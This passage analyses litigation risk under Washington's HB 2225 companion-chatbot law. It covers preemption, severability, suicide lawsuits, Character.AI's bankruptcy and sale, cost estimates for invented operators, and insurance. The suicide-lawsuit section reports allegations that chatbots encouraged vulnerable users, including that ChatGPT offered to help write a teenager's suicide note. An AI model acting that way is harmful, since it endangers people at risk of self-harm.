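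The broadest threat to HB 2225 is a Senate draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). How much of HB 2225 it would displace depends on the exceptions in its final wording.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after HB 2225 takes effect, and any of these bills that has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will control the new House, and Broadband Breakfast expects the leading bill there to protect stronger state rules.

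### Lawsuits to block the law

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block any state's companion chatbot law, even though California's has been in force since January. The industry may not think these laws are worth challenging. NPR notes that consumer advocates consider California's law, the model for many of the others, friendly to the industry. Washington's broader definition gives companies more reason to object.

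A company that wants to stop HB 2225 before January 1 has probably waited too long, because Governor Ferguson signed it more than eight months ago. In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over a law against AI tools that create fake nude images and asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect. The judge refused, and in September also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, and xAI appealed.

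Even a successful constitutional challenge might not end private claims. A company would normally sue the Attorney General, and an injunction against that office doesn't bind a subscriber who files her own case. Washington's state courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on constitutional questions, though they would take its view seriously. Operators could therefore have to raise the same defense in each private case until the Washington Supreme Court or the US Supreme Court settled it.

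### Which duties would survive

Section 8 of HB 2225 is a severability clause. If a court finds a provision invalid, either entirely or for certain people or circumstances, the rest of the law stays in force. A judge could therefore strike down the notice requirement only for adults using openly artificial companions, or protect only one kind of fiction.

Courts do not treat such clauses as conclusive. They also ask whether the remaining parts can work alone and whether legislators would have wanted them without the rest. Most of HB 2225 passes easily, because its duties barely depend on one another:

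| If a court refused to enforce | Operators would still have to |
|---|---|
| The notice to adults | Give hourly notices to known minors, observe the limits for minors, and maintain and publish a crisis protocol |
| The limits on suggestive dialogue and manipulation | Give every notice, keep sexually explicit content from minors, and maintain and publish a crisis protocol |
| The annual disclosure | Meet every other duty, including following a crisis protocol |
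| All limits on what the chatbot writes, because of Section 230 | Give the notices, detect crises, refer users to help and publish the disclosure |
| The definition of a companion chatbot | Do nothing under this law |

The duty to detect a crisis and refer the user to help is the hardest for operators to defeat, because none of these defenses applies well to it. Losing the annual disclosure requirement would hurt private plaintiffs much less than losing the limits on manipulation, which support some of their strongest claims.

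The severability clause does not limit what Congress can override. A federal statute could override several duties at once, or leave them all in place and remove only individuals' right to sue.

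## How much litigation companion companies should expect

HB 2225 will probably lead to few private lawsuits over lost money. Companion companies have more to fear from suits over deaths and serious injuries, which families can bring under other laws, and from the Attorney General, who doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. Nobody can measure these risks yet, but similar laws and earlier chatbot cases give some idea of their size.

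### The lawsuits that did not come

The closest comparison is the My Health My Data Act, Washington's health privacy law, most of which took effect in March 2024. Like HB 2225, it lets individuals sue through the CPA and has no statutory damages. Pinto and Nalaschi wrote in March 2026 that the many lawsuits widely expected under the act had "yet to materialize".

The best-known exception is *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Seattle in February 2025. Cassaundra Maxwell alleged that Amazon had collected people's location data through code inside other companies' apps, and that the data could reveal information about their health. She sued under federal wiretap law as well as the health privacy law. The wiretap law allows fixed damages without proof of a financial loss.

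Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act shows how much fixed damages matter. Plaintiffs also enforce that law through the CPA, and they can claim $500 for each misleading marketing email. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that the act covers any false or misleading subject line, such as one that misstates when a sale ends. Lawyers then filed dozens of class actions against retailers. Someone who received 40 such emails could claim $20,000 without having bought anything. By contrast, someone whose health data leaked without costing them money can claim nothing under the CPA.

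HB 2225 resembles the health privacy law much more than the email law. It may still attract somewhat more suits than the health law did, because many companion users pay for a subscription and can at least argue that they lost money. Users can also see when a notice is missing, whereas few people learn where an app sends their data.

California's SB 243 is too recent to provide much evidence of how damages of $1,000 per violation affect litigation. It took effect in January 2026, and the best-known chatbot cases concern earlier events.

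### Suits over deaths and injuries

NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots by September 2026, many of them involving children. Four of the cases it describes concern suicides:

| Who died | Age | Year of death | Company | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | 2023 | Character.AI | Settled |
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | 2024 | Character.AI | Settled |
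| Adam Raine | 16 | 2025 | OpenAI | Pending |
| Jonathan Gavalas | 36 | 2025 | Google | Pending |

All four died before SB 243 took effect, so their families could not base a claim on its duties. Suits like these rely mainly on negligence and product liability. The Raines also brought a claim under California's unfair competition law, but it is a minor part of a case about their son's death.

Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits brought by several families in January 2026. The companies didn't disclose what they paid, so other operators can't use those settlements to estimate their own liability. The only major ruling in those cases let the Setzer case proceed, before any jury had considered whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

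OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Google likewise said that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. These cases show that an operator can make referrals and still be sued, especially if its chatbot is also accused of encouraging the user. The Raines, for example, allege that ChatGPT offered to help write their son's suicide note.

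Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. One concerned a man from Oregon, but none of the seven came from Washington.

Washington has about 2.3% of the US population. If its residents sued at the national rate, they would account for fewer than two of NPR's 75 cases, or about one a year across the whole industry. That estimate could easily be too low for 2027, because chatbot use is growing and more lawyers now know how to bring these cases. HB 2225 will also give Washington families a clearer standard to cite when arguing that an operator was careless.

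### How Character.AI ended up in bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its business. Character Technologies' chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

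Litigation probably wasn't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. That is about $7 million a month, and the company's total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without any lawsuits.

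Lawsuits seem to have done more damage when Character.ai looked for a buyer. Its banker approached 28 potential buyers, received one unusable offer, and said that litigation and regulatory problems had deterred bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The banker had some reason to blame something other than the business itself. Still, a buyer could cut computing costs but could not know how much the next lawsuit over a death would cost.

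On October 14, forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026)). Washington's Attorney General, Nick Brown, was one of them, and his office's announcement, *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, mentions harm to children who use the chatbots and the company's handling of sensitive information.

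In the notice, the states told the court and any buyer which problems they expected a sale to address, and they reserved the right to object or sue later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states had investigated the company and negotiated over terms but had not reached an agreement before the bankruptcy. Only Kentucky had sued by then, in a January case that Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first of its kind by any state.

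The states wanted a buyer to verify ages with more than a birth date the user types in, maintain crisis safeguards, and stop making misleading claims about whether characters are human. The company's standard contract for buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). In November, 41 states and the District of Columbia, again including Washington, opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect users' privacy.

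A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

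### What bankruptcy does to users' claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company over its earlier conduct. Plaintiffs must file claims in the bankruptcy case by a deadline and share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the case have been paid. If $5 million remained to pay $100 million in claims, a subscriber owed $120 would receive $6. If consumers paid in advance for a service they never received, federal law gives up to $3,800 of each such claim priority over ordinary debts.

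Families with injury or wrongful death claims against a bankrupt company can have a federal trial court decide those claims instead of the bankruptcy judge. This doesn't increase the money available to pay the claims, so liability insurance may be the families' best source of compensation. They can also sue others who may share responsibility, since bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against only the bankrupt company. Kentucky, for example, sued Character.AI's founders as well as the company.

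States can generally keep enforcing their consumer protection laws against a bankrupt company, although they cannot collect a money judgment while the halt lasts. A company in bankruptcy must obey state law while it continues to operate. If the sale were delayed past January 1, Character.AI would itself have to comply with HB 2225, and the bankruptcy would not ordinarily block a suit over a new violation.

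The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A court order on those terms would normally prevent users from suing the buyer over what Character.AI did, but it would not excuse the buyer's own conduct. Anyone who offers the app in Washington from January 1 will be an operator under HB 2225 and must give the notices and run a crisis protocol, whether or not the sale contract mentions these duties.

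The company expects to close the sale around December 31, so Smirks and Pangs may own the app for one day before the law takes effect. It should have its notices ready before it takes over. It should also obtain Character.AI's log of crisis referrals, because it will need the log to publish a count for 2026.

The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, which reduces its risk. But the states believe that Character.AI misclassified many minors as adults because for years it did not check ages adequately. According to Giella, the chat histories are linked to risk scores that the company assigned to flagged users. If the buyer keeps a chat in which a girl gives her age, along with a score marking her as a suicide risk, it would have trouble claiming that it did not know her age or that she was at risk.

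Future plaintiffs also need to know whether a new owner could pay them. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs was incorporated on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder, and that a judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. Investors normally aren't liable for the debts of a company they own. If Smirks and Pangs holds little besides the app, a family that wins a large judgment against it may have no better chance of being paid than Character.AI's creditors.

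### Three invented operators

The largest possible liability of a company says little about what it will probably pay. Take a companion app with 20,000 Washington subscribers at $10 a month, a free general assistant with 500,000 Washington users, and a kitchenware shop whose bot remembers 3,000 Washington customers. Suppose each company violates HB 2225 once for every user during a year:

| | Companion app | General assistant | Shop's bot |
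|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund of all fees | $2.4 million | $0 | $0 |
| The same amount trebled | $7.2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 per user, as in Oregon | $20 million | $500 million | $3 million |
| Maximum ordinary penalties in a case by the Attorney General | $150 million | $3.75 billion | $22.5 million |

The Oregon row shows what Washington's legislators avoided by leaving out statutory damages. The penalties are so large because they assume $7,500 per user. A judge can set a much lower amount, and almost certainly would for a shop that forgot a notice. At $25 per user, the companion app would owe $500,000.

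#### The companion app

A subscriber who sues a companion app on behalf of all subscribers has to get past any arbitration clause, persuade a judge to certify a class, and prove an economic loss. Two possible violations show how much these hurdles matter. In one, the app openly sells AI companions but never shows the required notices. In the other, its payment screen falsely promises that trained staff review every conversation about suicide, and an economist attributes $30 of the $120 annual price to those reviews.

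The following assumptions are guesses, chosen to fit the strengths and weaknesses of each claim:

- If the app's terms contain an arbitration clause and a class waiver, a court enforces them 70% of the time.
- For the missing notices, a judge certifies the class 25% of the time, and a certified class wins 20% of the time and gets a full refund.
- For the false promise, both chances are 60%, and a winning class gets $30 per subscriber.
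- The app spends $150,000 on its own lawyers if arbitration ends the class action, $500,000 if the judge refuses to certify a class, and $1 million if the case goes to trial.
- If the class wins, the app also pays its lawyers for 1,500 hours at $500 an hour, or $750,000.

On average, one class action would then cost:

| Violation | Arbitration clause | Chance the class wins | Damages | Plaintiffs' fees | Defense costs | Total |
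|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing notices | No | 5% | $120,000 | $37,500 | $625,000 | $782,500 |
| Missing notices | Yes | 1.5% | $36,000 | $11,250 | $292,500 | $339,750 |
| False promise | No | 36% | $216,000 | $270,000 | $800,000 | $1,286,000 |
| False promise | Yes | 10.8% | $64,800 | $81,000 | $345,000 | $490,800 |

Defense costs are the largest item in every row, so the $7.2 million a plaintiff's lawyer might mention in a demand letter is a poor guide to what the company should set aside. Trebling would at most triple the amounts in the damages column, which matters mainly for the false promise.

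Defense costs also explain why a company might pay to settle a weak case. Suppose a judge certifies the class in a lawsuit over missing notices. The company has an 80% chance of winning, but it faces another $500,000 in defense costs and a 20% chance of owing $3.15 million in damages and fees. Continuing would cost it $1.13 million on average, so settling for any smaller amount would save it money on average.

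These are costs per lawsuit, and most companies may never face one. If lawsuits under the health privacy law are a guide, a 5% chance of a class action each year seems reasonable or even high. At that rate, a company with missing notices and an arbitration clause would have an expected cost of about $17,000 a year. A false promise on the payment screen would probably attract lawyers more often than missing notices would.

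The arbitration clause creates a risk of mass arbitration. At $1,900 per case, the app's operator would pay $1.9 million in filing fees for 1,000 individual claims, or $38,000 if its terms grouped the claims into batches of 50 with one fee per batch.

A death or serious injury could cost more than any of these class actions. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 30 of the app's 20,000 subscribers would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and an app for lonely people might see many more. Suppose an injury suit costs $1.5 million to defend and has a 30% chance of ending in a $5 million payment, for an average cost of $3 million. Even one such suit every hundred years would cost the app an average of $30,000 a year, and a single $5 million payment would exceed two years of its Washington revenue.

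#### The general assistant

The company that runs the free assistant has almost nothing to refund. A few users might have other losses, such as money spent finding out whether they were talking to a person, but those losses would differ too much between users for a class action. The company could also argue that its assistant isn't a companion chatbot.

None of this helps the company much in an injury case, because a family can sue for negligence or product liability even if HB 2225 doesn't apply. If the assistant drew injury suits at the same rate per user as the companion app, the company would face one every four years, at an average cost of $750,000 a year. That rate is pessimistic, because NPR's count implies only about one suit a year in the whole state. Even at a quarter of that rate, injury suits would cost the company far more than CPA claims over a missing notice.

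The assistant's operator also faces the largest potential penalties in a suit by the Attorney General. If it failed to publish its annual disclosure, a court might count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $7,500, or one violation for each of its 500,000 users. Counting by user seems excessive for a missing web page, but a company with that many users would be unwise to rely on a court agreeing.

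#### The shop

A kitchenware shop whose chatbot handles customer service may not be covered by HB 2225. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may "easily stray" into regulated territory, but a bot that only remembers which frying pan a customer bought is unlikely to.

The shop's customers paid only for pans, so they would struggle to prove a loss. The shop's main risk is a letter from a lawyer demanding, say, $10,000. If getting the case dismissed would cost $40,000, the shop might pay even though it would almost certainly win, because a successful defendant can't recover its legal fees under the CPA. Representative Barnard worried about this kind of case.

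The lack of statutory damages gives the shop some protection. A lawyer who filed the suit would have to work for free unless the client could prove an economic loss. If the chance of such a suit is 1% a year, the shop's average cost is $400 a year. Under a law that offered $1,000 per customer, the lawyer could demand $3 million in the letter, and the shop would have to take it much more seriously.

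### Whether insurance would pay

Insurers have begun to exclude claims about AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury arising from generative AI, which could include a user's suicide. The exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them, so an operator should check its own policy now and at every renewal.

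Even without an AI exclusion, a companion company can have coverage gaps. A general liability policy typically covers bodily injury but not refunds of subscription fees. Technology companies often also buy professional liability insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from a faulty service. But these policies commonly exclude bodily injury, and many also exclude refunds, civil penalties, multiplied damages or violations of consumer protection laws. An operator with both policies could have no coverage for a teenager's death if the general policy has an AI exclusion and the professional policy excludes bodily injury.

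Coverage for legal fees may be worth more than coverage for damages, since defense costs make up most of the companion app's estimated costs. In *Woo v. Fireman's Fund* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court held that an insurer must defend a lawsuit if the policy conceivably covers the allegations, even if the insurer may not have to pay the judgment. A policy that clearly excludes AI claims could still free the insurer from that duty.

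Operators should also check whether legal fees count toward the policy's limit. If they do, defending one class action to trial could use up a $1 million policy, leaving nothing for damages.

### What reduces the exposure most

The most valuable measure is a crisis system that works throughout a conversation, because injury suits cost the most per case. Showing a hotline number is not enough if the chatbot then helps the user plan a suicide. An operator should test the chatbot in long conversations where the user refuses help, and prevent it from discussing suicide methods or romanticizing death, however the user phrases the request.

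The same work also helps companies comply in other states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve states with companion chatbot laws require a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is AI. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A company that builds its system to that standard will usually satisfy Washington's less detailed one.

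Notices cost very little and prevent the violation that is easiest to prove. Operators should show them to everyone on schedule and record each one. Doing so matters more for the Attorney General's cases than for private ones, because a subscriber who knew the companion was an AI probably has no claim anyway.

For private claims, it is more important that everything the company tells customers is true. In the example, a false promise about reviewers costs much more than missing notices, even though it involves a quarter of the money per subscriber. Removing the sentence about reviewers would cost nothing. The company should compare the payment screen, the advertising and the published crisis protocol with the actual product whenever any of them changes.

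Companion companies should also stop their chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases. An operator that earns money from these requests would give up some revenue to avoid what may be the strongest class action under the law.

Quick refunds are a cheap way to end small disputes. If 2% of the app's subscribers complained and each got a full year's fees back, the company would pay $48,000, less than a sixth of the average cost of defending the weakest class action in the table.

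An arbitration clause with batching reduces the cost of class actions by more than half in both examples. However, it does not bind the Attorney General and may not bind a minor. It also does not make the product safer, so a company that relied on the clause and neglected its crisis system would protect itself against the smaller risk.

The shop has the simplest solution, which is to limit its bot to orders and products and turn off any memory it doesn't need for them.
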